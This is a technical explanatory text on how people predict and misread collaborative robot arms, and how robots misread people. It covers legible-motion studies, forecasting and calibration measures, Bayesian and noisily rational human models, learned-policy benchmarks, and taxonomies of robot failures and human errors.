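Suppose that if the arm takes the gasket first, it can finish in two orders of equal length, so the worker has a 50% chance of guessing right. If it takes the shaft first, the two ways to finish are 5 and 8 units long, and the worker's chance of guessing right is 1/(1 + exp(−3)), or 95%. It might therefore be better for the arm to start with the shaft, even if the whole job takes slightly longer. In the two-path example, the destination was fixed and only the path could change. Here the planner can also change the later actions to make them easier to guess.

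Fisac and colleagues tested the measure online with 200 people, who watched a robot visit none, one or two of the five or six targets on a screen and then clicked on the rest in the order they expected. The calculated probability and people's accuracy had a correlation of 0.87. This strongly supports the model of the observer, at least in a task where the only thing to minimize is distance. People were most accurate when the number of moves they saw matched the number the planner had assumed. But the researchers had selected layouts where the theoretical gain was large, so the benefit in an ordinary task is probably smaller.

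A planner designed for people who would see the robot's first two moves sometimes chose odd opening moves to make the rest easier to predict. People who saw both moves predicted the rest well, but many disliked the robot, and one participant noted its "weird starting points". Fisac and colleagues suspect that a planner should weigh predictability at several stages, because people also try to predict the opening moves.

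In a later experiment, 14 people steered a small robot around a room to disable sensors before a larger robot reached them. Participants succeeded more often when the larger robot's first move made its remaining moves clear than when it took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with the robot when it made the clearer first move.

### Asking people what happens next

A formula can help engineers choose between motions, but showing that people can predict the arm requires evidence from people. The assessor first has to choose participants, who at the workbench should include trained workers, people in their first hour at the bench, and passers-by. The engineers who built the arm should not take part, because they know too much about it for their predictions to be useful evidence.

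The basic test is to stop a recording of a robot and ask people what it will do next. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), each participant watched ten clips of a moving robot, each about ten seconds long. After each clip, they chose the robot's next action from a list that included turning left and letting a pedestrian go ahead, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

For the workbench, the assessor might stop the clip 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 seconds after the arm starts to move and offer four answers: "hand me the part", "go to the bin", "stop" and "can't tell". Using several stopping points gives the assessor a curve to compare with the calculated one. All the times and scores in this test are invented.

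Overall accuracy can be misleading. If 90% of the recorded movements are hand-overs, a participant who always predicts a hand-over scores 90% without looking at the arm. A participant who watches the light and is right 88% of the time for every action scores lower but is much safer to have at the bench. The assessor should therefore report accuracy separately for each action.

Confidence also matters, because a worker who is unsure will probably wait. Forecasts are calibrated if those made with 80% confidence come true about 80% of the time. To check this, the assessor needs people to answer in probabilities, since a 5 on a seven-point scale doesn't correspond to any agreed probability. The Brier score measures accuracy and calibration together. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't,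 so lower scores are better.

Someone who gives a 90% probability of a hand-over every time scores 0.09 on this test, compared with 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. On the bin movements alone, where a hand may be in the way, the first person scores 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1.

A correct forecast also has to come early enough for the worker to act on it. If the arm reaches the area around the worker's hands 0.9 seconds after it starts, the assessor should count the forecasts that were correct and left the worker time to pull back. An average reaction time of 0.5 seconds would be reassuring only if few people took twice as long.

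Stopping a real arm in mid-movement is harder than stopping a video. In a 2026 experiment on shared control, reported in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues paused a simulation to question participants but left the questions out when using a real arm, partly for safety. At a live bench, the assessor can record when the worker's hand starts to move forward or back, and how often the worker presses stop or pushes the arm away. These interventions are useful evidence but hard to interpret, because a worker who never intervenes may predict the arm perfectly or may not have noticed a problem.

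The test should also cover bad conditions. Some participants could listen for a word on the radio while they watch, and some clips should show the arm partly hidden or the light stuck on the wrong colour. To show with 95% confidence that people mispredict an event less than 1% of the time, the assessor needs about 300 independent forecasts with no errors, and forecasts from the same person are not fully independent. The assessor should spread out the staged faults, since people react differently once a robot has failed repeatedly.

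A study could also ask participants to forecast whether the arm will succeed, because someone who correctly predicts where it is going may still not know that it is about to drop the part. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), researchers asked people to predict the success of robots that run on large general-purpose neural networks. Of the four kinds of information they tested, only an estimated success rate for the task significantly improved the forecasts, and even with it people were right only 61.9% of the time.

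### When people only feel that they can predict it

Questionnaires are easier to run than forecasting tests, but until recently researchers mostly wrote their own. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2025, *Scientific Reports*) introduced a standard questionnaire called TOROS. The researchers started with 64 statements and ended with 26, each with seven possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements are grouped into illegibility, explainability and predictability. The work involved 1,223 people across three stages, and the scale is available in English, German and Italian.

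The scale is useful for comparing how people perceive two designs, and it is much better than a single question such as "Is the robot predictable?" But it measures perceived transparency. In the first experiment, 322 people judged picture stories about a robot on its way to a charging station. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest that people who understand something may also feel they can predict it. Someone who has understood "hands busy" might therefore rate the arm as highly predictable without being able to tell where it will go next.

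*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) presents a six-item questionnaire and evidence of a gap between how predictable a system feels and how well people can forecast its behaviour. People's scores helped predict how accurate their forecasts would be. But explanations changed how predictable the system felt without making forecasts more accurate, and when the researchers made the system behave more randomly, forecasts got worse while the system felt no less predictable. Workers might therefore keep rating a robot arm as predictable after an update has made it erratic.

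Asking users whether they need more information has a similar weakness. Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach (2026) observe that people may not feel a lack of transparency even when they don't understand what a technology is doing.

An assessor can use both kinds of measure, as long as a good questionnaire result never makes up for poor forecasts:

| Measure | What it can show at the workbench | What it can miss |
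|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from stopped clips | Whether people can tell the bin from a hand-over, and how early | How they act under pressure |
| Calibration | Whether confident people are right | Errors too rare to occur in the test |
| Reaction time and hand movements | Whether people respond before the arm arrives | What they expected it to do |
| Interventions | When people correct or stop the arm | Surprises that they notice too late |
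| Questionnaire | Whether people feel able to predict the arm | Confident mistakes |

A questionnaire is probably most useful for finding people whose ratings of the robot's predictability don't match how well they predict it. A new worker who rates the arm as highly predictable but predicts most of its bin movements wrongly needs more training, or a better signal, before working beside it.

### Experiments with legible motion

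The forecasting test goes back to the 2013 work by Dragan and colleagues. Participants watched the first part of a recorded reaching motion by a simple dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human, then named the goal they thought it had and rated their confidence. The researchers counted a motion as more legible if people identified the goal correctly sooner and with more confidence. The results supported their claim that predictability and legibility can conflict in practice, but the participants only watched and had no task of their own.

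Liu and colleagues had twenty people use a joystick to steer a disc on a screen towards one of two objects that lay in almost the same direction. Software guessed which object each person wanted and helped steer the disc. The assisting motion itself conveyed the guess, whereas Belsare and colleagues had used a tablet or headphones. It did so by favouring movements that would be unlikely if the goal were the other object. The researchers tested assistance with no such preference, a medium one and a strong one. They paused each of the 300 trials halfway and asked the participant which goal the software had inferred.

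| | No preference | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants identified the inferred goal | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Participants felt understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness, out of 10 | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Collaboration, out of 10 | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

With ordinary assistance, people did little better than a coin toss at predicting the robot. The medium setting brought almost all of the improvement. The strong setting made the motion seem more intuitive but didn't improve the collaboration, and some participants found it too assertive. Designers should therefore look for the weakest signal that people read reliably.

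The 96% and 99% may slightly overstate how well the method works. Participants knew their own goal, so anyone who felt understood could name it without working anything out from the motion. Trials in which the software is confident and wrong would help check this. Liu and colleagues did not test such cases, and they warn that clear, forceful assistance could make a wrong guess harder to ignore.

They also ran 150 trials in which 15 people steered a real arm towards one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. With legible assistance, participants moved the joystick 27% less and rated the collaboration at 8.17 instead of 5.28, but the task took 12% longer. The reduced steering suggests that participants recognised the arm's goal and let it continue, though the researchers did not ask them to predict the goal.

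In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 people walked back and forth along a two-metre-wide corridor while a robot came towards them. The study compared five robot controllers. One signalled the robot's destination, three signalled the side on which it would pass, and one added no signal. Another 45 people did the same with three of the controllers while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone.

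The researchers measured how long before the closest approach the person and the robot were already on course to pass at least 0.8 metres apart. A longer time means that the two settled the conflict earlier.

| What the robot's motion signalled | Attentive people | Distracted people |
|---|---|---|
| Passing side, adapted to the person ("Social Momentum") | 1.63 s | 2.35 s |
| Passing side, adapted by another method | 1.16 s | 1.78 s |
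| Passing side, chosen at random in advance | 1.22 s | Not tested |
| No added signal | 0.28 s | 0.81 s |
| Destination | 0.08 s | Not tested |

Signalling the destination was useless because everybody knew the robot was going to the other end of the corridor. People needed to know which way to step. The workbench designer could likewise make the arm show early which side of the worker's hands it will pass, even if the worker already knows where it will finish.

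This measure reflects how the robot moves as well as what people understood. A robot that swerves early will settle the conflict early even if the person can't see it. The robot did 23% of the avoiding with Social Momentum and only 9% when it signalled its destination, so some of the gain probably came from the robot doing more of the avoiding. Goyal and colleagues also chose this measure after the experiment, when a direct question had shown no difference. They had asked people whether they could quickly tell "where the robot wants to go", which is a poor question in a corridor with two ends because the destination is easy to guess.

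Distracted people's questionnaire ratings did not differ significantly between the controllers. But conflicts ended earlier with both adaptive controllers, and people changed speed less abruptly with Social Momentum than with no added signal. An assessor who relied on the ratings would have concluded that legible motion does not help distracted people.

### Lights, speech and gestures

The workbench arm also has a light, and the meaning of a robot's lights may be less obvious than designers think. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) compared two ways for a wheeled robot to convey the same messages. It either used coloured lights on its base or carried a small humanoid robot that spoke, turned its head and gestured. The researchers analysed answers from 97 people who watched videos online and 139 visitors who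 saw the robot in a Munich museum.

| Message | Understood with lights | Understood with speech and gestures |
|---|---|---|
| About to turn | 33% | 77% |
| Wants attention | 39% | 85% |
| Error | 77% | 91% |

The robot signalled a turn with a yellow light that swept along its side, like a car's indicator. Only a third of people understood it, perhaps because they didn't connect a robot in a museum with a car. More people understood the red light for an error because they already associate red with faults. Schreiter and colleagues conclude that lights are "equally effective" for errors, but speech and gestures had a significant advantage in their own data.

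The lights were clearer in one case, which shows that more expressive signals are not always easier to understand. When something blocked the robot's path, 77% of people recognised a problem from the red light, compared with 54% when the humanoid spoke and pointed and 28% when it pointed without speaking.

The workbench arm's blue and white signals have no everyday meaning, so an untrained visitor could hardly guess which one means the bin. A worker can learn the code in a minute, but the designer should test newcomers both before and after they learn it. A small arrow pointing at the bin might need no training.

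Schreiter and colleagues also found that the average share of correct answers was much lower when people watched the real robot in the museum (35%) than when they watched online (65%), with the biggest drop for lights. The two groups were different people, and museum visitors watched in groups of up to 30, some from poor angles. But a worker leaning over a pump also sees the robot from a poor angle, so a manufacturer that tests its signals only on video should expect worse results at the bench.

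### What a short experiment leaves out

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and none tested whether people still notice a bent path or a light after a month of working beside the workbench arm, which makes 1,440 movements in a shift. Regular exposure might make the signals easier to read, or the worker might stop looking and rely on habit.

The robots were also slow. The real arm in Liu and colleagues' experiment moved at no more than 5 centimetres per second, a tenth of the speed assumed in the two-path example, and the hallway robot moved at 0.33 metres per second. People have far more time to interpret a robot this slow, and misreading it is likely to do less harm. Goyal and colleagues tested one person at a time, mostly young adults from a university, and Liu and colleagues used only two possible goals. With six bins and a colleague reaching across the bench, a swing that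 rules out one destination may point to another.

A plant can answer some of these questions for its own arm by repeating the forecasting test with the same workers after a month and after every software update, using clips from the bench at full speed. If accuracy on the bin movements has dropped from 95% to 80% while the questionnaire scores have gone up, the workers have got used to the arm without getting better at predicting it.

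## Modelling how people and robots misread each other

A forecasting test can show that newcomers mispredict the arm's trips to the bin, but not why. They may have the wrong idea of what the arm is for, or the right idea but too little time. The arm's software also has to predict the worker, and a test of people won't reveal the software's mistakes. Engineers use probabilities to model how the worker misreads the arm and how the arm misreads the worker, which helps them decide whether the bench needs a clearer signal or a more cautious controller.

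### Where a misreading can start

Leusmann, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction*, divide an exchange between a person and a robot into six steps, each of which can add uncertainty. At the workbench, the loop might run like this:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| The person interprets the robot's signs of doubt | The worker sees the arm slow down and wonders why |
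| The person is unsure what to do | The worker can't decide whether to take the part or finish a screw |
| The person shows this doubt | The worker's hand hovers |
| The robot detects the person's doubt | The camera software has to classify a hovering hand |
| The robot is unsure about the situation | The network gives "hands free" a score of 0.55 |
| The robot shows its own doubt | The arm slows down |

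The last step leads back to the first, so a little hesitation by the person or the robot can cause more hesitation in the other. Leusmann and colleagues wrote mainly about robots that talk with people, but the loop applies equally to a robot arm that doesn't talk.

They are too optimistic in writing that a robot's own uncertainty can be measured directly, as the accuracy of its predictions. The workbench network might classify a black glove as a tool with a score of 0.97, and the arm would then show no uncertainty. Engineers would find this error only by checking the network against images people have labelled.

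People may also fail to notice when a robot signals that it is uncertain. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, staged situations in which a delivery robot got stuck on a street. A pair of lenses flipped open to reveal screens showing what the robot could not identify. In the first days most people walked past, and adding a waving flagpole made no significant difference. A worker has more reason to look at the arm than a passer-by has to look at a delivery robot, but may still miss its signal while busy with a pump.

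The right response also depends on what is uncertain. If the worker says "put it there" and the software can't determine whether "there" is the bin or the bench, the meaning is uncertain, and a question would settle it. If the worker silently moves a hand forward, the software has to infer the intention, and the next few centimetres of movement will usually help. If the worker clearly wants the part but reaches for it half a second late, the execution and timing are uncertain. Neither a question nor further observation would remove that uncertainty, so the designer has to leave a margin of time or space. Parliament's phrase "uncertainty in interpretation and action" covers all three cases.

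*UncerTax* (Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues, 2026) classifies uncertainties in self-adaptive robots along 13 dimensions, including when they arise, how risky they are and whether they spread through the system. Engineers can use this taxonomy to check for uncertainties they have missed. One dimension separates randomness ("aleatory" uncertainty) from lack of knowledge ("epistemic" uncertainty), which more information can reduce. The taxonomy classes human interaction errors, unexpected human behaviour and less experienced users as aleatory. That label fits inexperienced users poorly, because their main problem is that they don't yet know the robot. An engineer who relied on it might add a safety margin when an hour of training would help more.

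### A newcomer with two ideas about the arm

Measures of predictability for a known goal assume that the observer already has the right idea of the robot. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, describe an observer who isn't sure. This observer holds several models of the robot, each with its own goals and abilities, and gives each a probability. To forecast the next action, the observer averages over the models:

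P(next action) = Σ P(next action | model) · P(model)

Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the arm is a "handing-over robot", which extends towards the worker with probability 0.95. The newcomer gives the remaining 0.3 to a "sorting robot", which does so with probability 0.10 and otherwise goes to the bin. These numbers are invented, like the others for the workbench. The newcomer's forecast that the arm will extend is:

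0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.665 + 0.030 = 0.695

Someone who knew which robot it was would predict the handing-over robot correctly 95% of the time and the sorting robot 90% of the time. The newcomer, who doesn't know which it is, has a best guess of a hand-over, with only a 69.5% chance of being right. A label on the arm identifying the robot would raise the expected accuracy to 93.5% without changing how the arm moves.

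A single observation can give the newcomer much of the information on the label. By Bayes' rule, the newcomer shifts belief towards whichever model made the observed action more likely. If the arm extends, the handing-over model accounts for 0.665 of the 0.695 total probability of that action, so belief in the model rises to 0.665/0.695, or 0.957.

| What the newcomer has seen | Belief in the handing-over robot | Forecast that the arm will extend next time |
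|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.70 | 0.695 |
| One hand-over | 0.957 | 0.913 |
| One trip to the bin | 0.115 | 0.198 |

The real arm hands over parts when the worker's hands appear free and otherwise uses the bin, so both of the newcomer's ideas are wrong. After a single hand-over, the newcomer is 91% sure of another, and may reach out with one hand while holding a screwdriver in the other.

Sreedharan and colleagues allow for this kind of mistake by adding an "unknown" model for the possibility that none of the observer's ideas is right. In this model the robot is equally likely to do anything, and the model starts with a low probability. Suppose the newcomer gives it 0.05, divides the rest between the other two models in the same ratio as before, and then sees a hand-over, a bin trip, a hand-over and a bin trip. The probability of the unknown model rises to 0.45. After one more hand-over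 and one more bin trip it is 0.74, and the newcomer's forecast of a hand-over is 0.45, close to chance. More watching won't help much until the newcomer thinks of the right rule, which the "hands busy" display would show at once.

Adding the unknown model also corrects the formula for legible motion, which favoured swings so wide that they confused real observers. In the two-path example, suppose the unknown model again starts with a probability of 0.05, and makes every path a tenth as likely as a straight path is for a robot with a known goal. At the bend of the moderate swing, the probability that the arm is heading for the bin is 0.91, almost the same as without the unknown model. At the bend of the very wide swing, adding the unknown model lowers that probability from 0.98 to 0.70, and most of the difference goes to the unknown model. The observer can tell that the arm isn't heading for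 the hand, but suspects that it isn't heading for the bin either.

### How the software predicts the worker

Software that predicts people often uses a "noisily rational" model, in which people are more likely to choose actions that serve their goal better. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used it to steer a small drone around a walking person:

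P(u | x) = exp(β · Q(x, u)) / Σ exp(β · Q(x, u′))

Here x is the person's position, u is an action, and Q measures how well that action serves the goal. The sum runs over every action u′ the person could take. For someone walking to a known spot, Q is minus the total of the next step's length and the distance left after it, so detours score lower. β determines how strongly the person favours better actions.

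Suppose the workbench software assumes that the worker wants the part. Moving a hand towards the part then has a Q of 0, moving it sideways has a Q of −1, and pulling it back has a Q of −2.

| β | Towards the part | Sideways | Back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

Researchers traditionally called β the person's rationality. According to *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021), most methods that infer a person's intent in order to share control with them keep β fixed. Fisac and colleagues instead treat β as the software's confidence in its own model. This makes more sense at the workbench, where a worker who reaches sideways for a screwdriver is rational and the software is wrong only because its model leaves out the screwdriver.

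The software estimates β from the worker's movements. It assigns a probability to each of several values of β and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every movement. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.9 for β = 3 and 0.1 for β = 0, and the worker moves a hand sideways twice.

| | Probability that β = 0 | Forecast: towards the part | Forecast: anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
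| After one sideways movement | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| After two | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

With β fixed at 3, the forecast would stay at 0.95 however often the worker reached elsewhere. The adaptive version gives a reason to slow the arm or keep it away from the worker after the second movement. The software detects only that its forecast has become unreliable, not what the worker wants. Fisac and colleagues also give older evidence less weight over time, so confidence can recover once the person behaves as expected again.

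In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), other researchers apply the same idea to robots that learn from people who demonstrate a task or push the arm. A low β means that none of the objectives the robot knows explains what the person did. At the workbench, checking for a low β might keep the arm from learning the wrong objective when someone bumps into it.

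### When the software is confidently wrong

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone flew through the same space. They compared β fixed at 10 (high confidence), β fixed at 0.05 (low confidence) and an adaptive β. In one set-up, people walked around a coffee spill that the software had no information about. With high confidence, the drone kept to its course and came dangerously close to the person. With adaptive confidence, it almost always stayed at a safe distance and arrived sooner than with either fixed value.

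Surprisingly, the low-confidence drone also came closer to people than the adaptive one did, so permanent caution doesn't seem a good substitute for detecting when a prediction fails. When people walked to a destination the software hadn't been given, all three versions kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster. The walkers were recordings, so they could not dodge the drone or be startled by it.

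Adapting also takes time. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculated how soon such software could become 90% sure that its model of a person was wrong. For a simulated pedestrian in a bookshop, the best case ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person started. It took longer if the software began confident in its model, or if the person was in a cramped corner, where the few possible moves were consistent with almost any destination.

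A workbench is also cramped, with the part, the screwdriver and the bin all within reach. If the arm reaches the worker's hands 0.9 seconds after it starts, a delay like the one in the bookshop would mean the software adapts too late to help during that movement. Bajcsy and colleagues assumed one observation about every 0.45 seconds, and a faster camera would help. But images taken a few milliseconds apart are nearly identical, and the formula would count each one as new evidence, so the software's confidence could also drop or recover too easily.

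*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes software that estimates a person's goal and β together, updating its predictions 125 times a second, and can do this for several people at once. This nearly eliminates the calculation delay, but the software still has to wait until the person does something informative.

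Bajcsy and colleagues also simulated what happens when a robot commits to a prediction too soon. A self-driving car had to turn left while an oncoming car might either turn or go straight. It first followed a path that was safe in both cases, then chose a path for whichever case seemed more likely. If it started with even odds or favoured the wrong case, and chose after a third of a second, the average result was a collision. When it waited for the longest time it could need to reach 90% confidence, it stayed more than half a metre from the other car on average, whatever odds it started with.

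The workbench arm could do the same and start along a path that suits both the hand and the bin. However, this conflicts with legible motion. If the arm commits to a target later, it is less likely to misread the worker, but the worker has less time to read the arm. The arm could instead pause before it moves, choose once, and then move legibly. Handling each part would then take slightly longer.

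### Misreadings by learned policies

A learned policy usually has no β or list of human goals. Whatever it has learned about people is spread through the network, so engineers have to test it to find its misreadings. *HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three learned policies in 13 simulated tasks, after training them on 50 examples of each task. The tasks fall into three groups according to what the simulated person does.

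| The person's role | Best success rate | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Instructs the robot by gesture or demonstration | 53% | Misunderstanding the cue, or starting before it is complete |
| Works with the robot, for example in a hand-over | 50% | Acting too early or too late |
| Interferes with the task | 10% | Continuing the original plan |

Failures in joint work often occurred even though the policy was pursuing the right goal, so better recognition of what the person wants would not have been enough. All three policies succeeded in 10% of the interference tasks but had perfect scores for doing the steps in the right order, so checking only the order would not have revealed the problem.

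In a small test on a real robot arm, a policy trained only on real examples succeeded in 3 of 30 trials. Adding simulated examples with people in them raised this to 13. Liu and colleagues warn that their benchmark is not a real-world safety evaluation, since simulated people are less varied and less ambiguous than real ones. Two of the policies use models from 2025 and the third dates from 2023, so newer ones may do better.

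In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) collected 164 hours of demonstrations in which an operator controlled a real two-armed robot beside another person. They then trained two policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, on about 200 examples for each of six tasks. In 20 trials of each task, π0.5's success rate ranged from 45% to 95%. When a policy misread the person, it typically started the next step before the person had finished, collided with them, or went to a different object from the one they were pointing at.

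Song and colleagues traced some of these failures to the demonstrations. In an early version, the person pointed immediately after the robot received its instruction, and the trained policy began to act before the gesture. When they varied the wait before pointing, up to 30 seconds, the new policy waited for gestures that came as much as four minutes later. In another early version, the operators stopped the arms when someone approached but didn't pull them back, and the trained policy often collided with people. After the operators started pulling the arms back, the policy learned to do so too.

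They also measured how the final policies responded to people:

| | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Retreated when a person's arm came into its way, sorting waste | 100% of 43 events | 89% of 47 |
| The same, packing boxes | 100% of 49 events | 95% of 63 |
| Delay after the person finished their step, cleaning shelves | 2.5 s (± 0.9) | 4.4 s (± 3.2) |
| Delay after a gesture, storing food | 3.0 s (± 0.6) | 6.4 s (± 4.4) |

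The figures in brackets are standard deviations, which matter as much as the averages. A worker can get used to a robot that always responds after two and a half seconds. But if the delay is sometimes one second and sometimes eight, the worker may conclude that the robot has not detected them and reach in just as it starts. The measured delays also exclude some of the worst behaviour, because Song and colleagues timed only events before any failure in a trial.

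The perfect retreat rates are hard to compare with HRIBench's 10%, because success in HRIBench required the robot to finish the task properly after the interference as well as avoid the person. π0.5 also had trouble with a situation that wasn't in its training data. When two people sorted waste beside it, it avoided a collision in 44 of 46 events, and both collisions happened when the two people moved at the same time.

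The gesture tests are weak because the spoken-style instruction already identified the target, for example as the third container from the left, and the person pointed to the same one. In the doughnut-serving task, a policy trained without people did about as well as one trained with them, so success there is poor evidence that a policy understands pointing. A better test would leave the target out of the instruction, or have the person point somewhere else and define in advance which cue the policy should follow.

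The average success of π0.5 over the six tasks also fell, from 76% to 64%, with people whose build differed from that of the person in the training examples. Most of the extra failures were in handling objects, but the policies also followed pointing gestures less reliably. Testing with one engineer at the workbench would therefore not be enough, particularly if that engineer appears in the training images.

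### Objections to simple models of people

The worker who reaches out without checking the light is acting on habit. People are not really optimisers with some random noise added, but a noisily rational model describes them that way, so it treats this reach as one unlikely mistake among many when it is probably the most likely mistake at the bench. Fisac and colleagues can reply that β measures how well the model fits, whatever the reason for a poor fit. This is a good answer once the worker has begun to act unexpectedly, but it doesn't help the software predict the first reach. A better model would include habit as a possible explanation of the worker's behaviour and estimate its probability from observed errors.

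The models also tend to leave out how people respond to the robot. Fisac and colleagues assumed that walkers don't notice the drone, and considered this cautious because a person who does notice will usually keep away. The assumption is reasonable for a drone but not for the workbench, where the worker reaches out because the arm has moved. The workbench software should model the worker as responding to the arm's movement and the colour of the light.

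Sreedharan and colleagues simplify in a similar way. They assume the observer doesn't expect the robot to adapt to her, and they consider only single encounters. They acknowledge that someone who knows a robot is trying to communicate may accept an odd movement as a message. After a month at the bench, the worker may likewise know that the camera detects free hands, and hold up an empty palm to ask for a part. Software that models only reaching movements would misread this. Interpreting it correctly would require a model of what the worker believes about the software, and such nested beliefs quickly become hard to calculate.

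How closely real observers follow Bayes' rule is also uncertain. Sreedharan and colleagues cite evidence that people reason this way, but they illustrate their own framework with an imaginary office robot and do not test it on people. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) starts from the same noisily rational formula and adds a "plan predictability bias" to account for how people infer intentions. For the workbench, the exact form of the bias matters less than checking the calculated beliefs against newcomers' answers. If newcomers are still only 75% sure of a hand-over after seeing one, the engineers should replace the 0.913.

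A neural network trained on recorded movements could predict people instead, but Lu and colleagues object that such networks need a lot of computing power, may be too slow, and are hard to use in safety-critical situations because they are black boxes. The objection about computing power is not very strong, since their own method runs on a graphics processor. The objection about black boxes is better, because with their method an engineer can look up which movement caused a drop in β and which goal the software had assumed.

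*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) combines the two approaches. A predictor produces a range of likely human actions, and the software divides the variance of that range by β. If β falls from 1 to 0.25, the range becomes twice as wide, and the robot has to avoid more space.

Engineers can check any predictor against recordings from the bench. Fisac and colleagues' drone rejected any plan with more than a 1% chance of collision along the way, but the real chance can be higher if the predictions are wrong. Suppose the workbench software gives a set of hand movements a combined probability of 1%, but the worker makes one of them 5% of the time in the recordings. The software is then overconfident, and the arm will hit the worker's hand more often than its designers calculated.

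## Listing robot failures and human errors and estimating their rates

A model of how the worker and the arm misread each other covers only the mistakes its engineers thought to include. For example, the simplest models of people leave out habit, and the formulas for legible motion don't account for a light that sticks on blue. Engineers therefore also need a list of what can go wrong at the bench and some idea of how often each failure or error happens.

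### What counts as a failure

Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 52 studies of how people deal with failing robots. They adopted three terms from earlier researchers. A fault is anything that causes an error, an error is a system state that can lead to a failure, and a failure is a departure from the ideal, normal or correct service. An error here is a state of the machine, unlike a human error. At the workbench, dust on the lens (the fault) might make the software classify an empty hand as busy (the error), so the part goes to the bin (the failure).

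Their definition of failure also covers behaviour that is intended but unexpected, because people sometimes mistake it for a malfunction. A robot arm that swings wide to make its goal clear would count as failing if a worker thought it had broken down. This definition suits an analysis of predictability, though it is awkward for an engineer who only wants to count broken parts.

Most classifications sort failures by cause. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) used 10 studies of ground robots in search and rescue or military work. It separated physical failures, such as those of sensors, power or communications, from human failures, which people introduce when designing or operating the robot. Honig and Oron-Gilad instead separate technical failures, in hardware or software, from interaction failures, which include human errors and breaches of social norms. *Oops,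 I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) cites another division, between performance errors that impair the task and social errors such as interrupting someone. *Taxonomy of trust relevant failures and mitigation strategies* (2020) has a separate category for failures of expectation.

Seven kinds of robot failure are probably enough for the workbench. For each kind, the table gives an example of an announced failure, which the robot shows, and an example of a silent one.

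| Kind of failure | Announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A motor overheats, and the arm stops and flashes red | The light sticks on blue |
| Software | The controller crashes, and a separate circuit stops the arm and flashes red | The arm acts on a choice left over from the previous part |
| Perception | The software detects a blocked lens and stops the arm with a signal | The network classes a black glove as a tool |
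| Planning | The software finds no safe path, and the arm waits and signals | The arm releases the part just beside the bin |
| Grasping | The gripper senses that it is empty, and the arm stops and signals | The arm "hands over" an empty gripper |
| Communication | The controller loses contact with the light and stops the arm with a signal | A command to the light gets lost, so the old colour stays on |
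| Social | The arm interrupts the worker, then backs off and signals that it will wait | The arm keeps pushing a part towards a worker who is talking to a colleague |

The column usually matters more to the worker than the row. Designers can move many failures from the right-hand column to the left. A pressure sensor in the gripper would be enough for the empty grasp, and a small light sensor on the wrist would be enough for the stuck light. The black glove is much harder to move because the software has no independent way to detect the network's error.

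### Five kinds of human error

None of the 52 studies that Honig and Oron-Gilad reviewed focused on human errors. They took their classification of these errors from the psychologist James Reason. In his scheme, a slip is a right intention carried out wrongly, a lapse is a failure of memory or attention, a mistake is a wrong intention, and a violation is deliberate. They point out that Carlson and Murphy's scheme had only slips and mistakes.

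The engineer Alan Swain's older scheme separates errors of omission, where someone fails to do what is required, from errors of commission, where someone does something wrong or unnecessary (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*). An assessor watching a video can apply it without guessing what the person was thinking. But the assessor needs Reason's scheme to choose a remedy, because training may prevent mistakes but does little to prevent slips.

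The list for the workbench mixes the two approaches. Human errors can also be announced or silent, depending on whether the worker notices the error and shows it.

| Kind of error | The worker notices and shows it | Nobody notices in time |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The worker takes a bin trip for a hand-over, then sees the white light and presses stop | The worker keeps reaching |
| Slip | The worker presses the wrong button and cancels at once | The worker's elbow nudges the bin out of place |
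| Omission | The worker remembers the full bin and pauses the arm to empty it | Parts pile up until one falls off |
| Mistimed action | The worker reaches too early, pulls back and waits | The worker puts down the screwdriver just after the camera has checked for free hands |
| Misuse | The worker tapes over a dazzling light and tells the supervisor | The next shift doesn't know about the tape |

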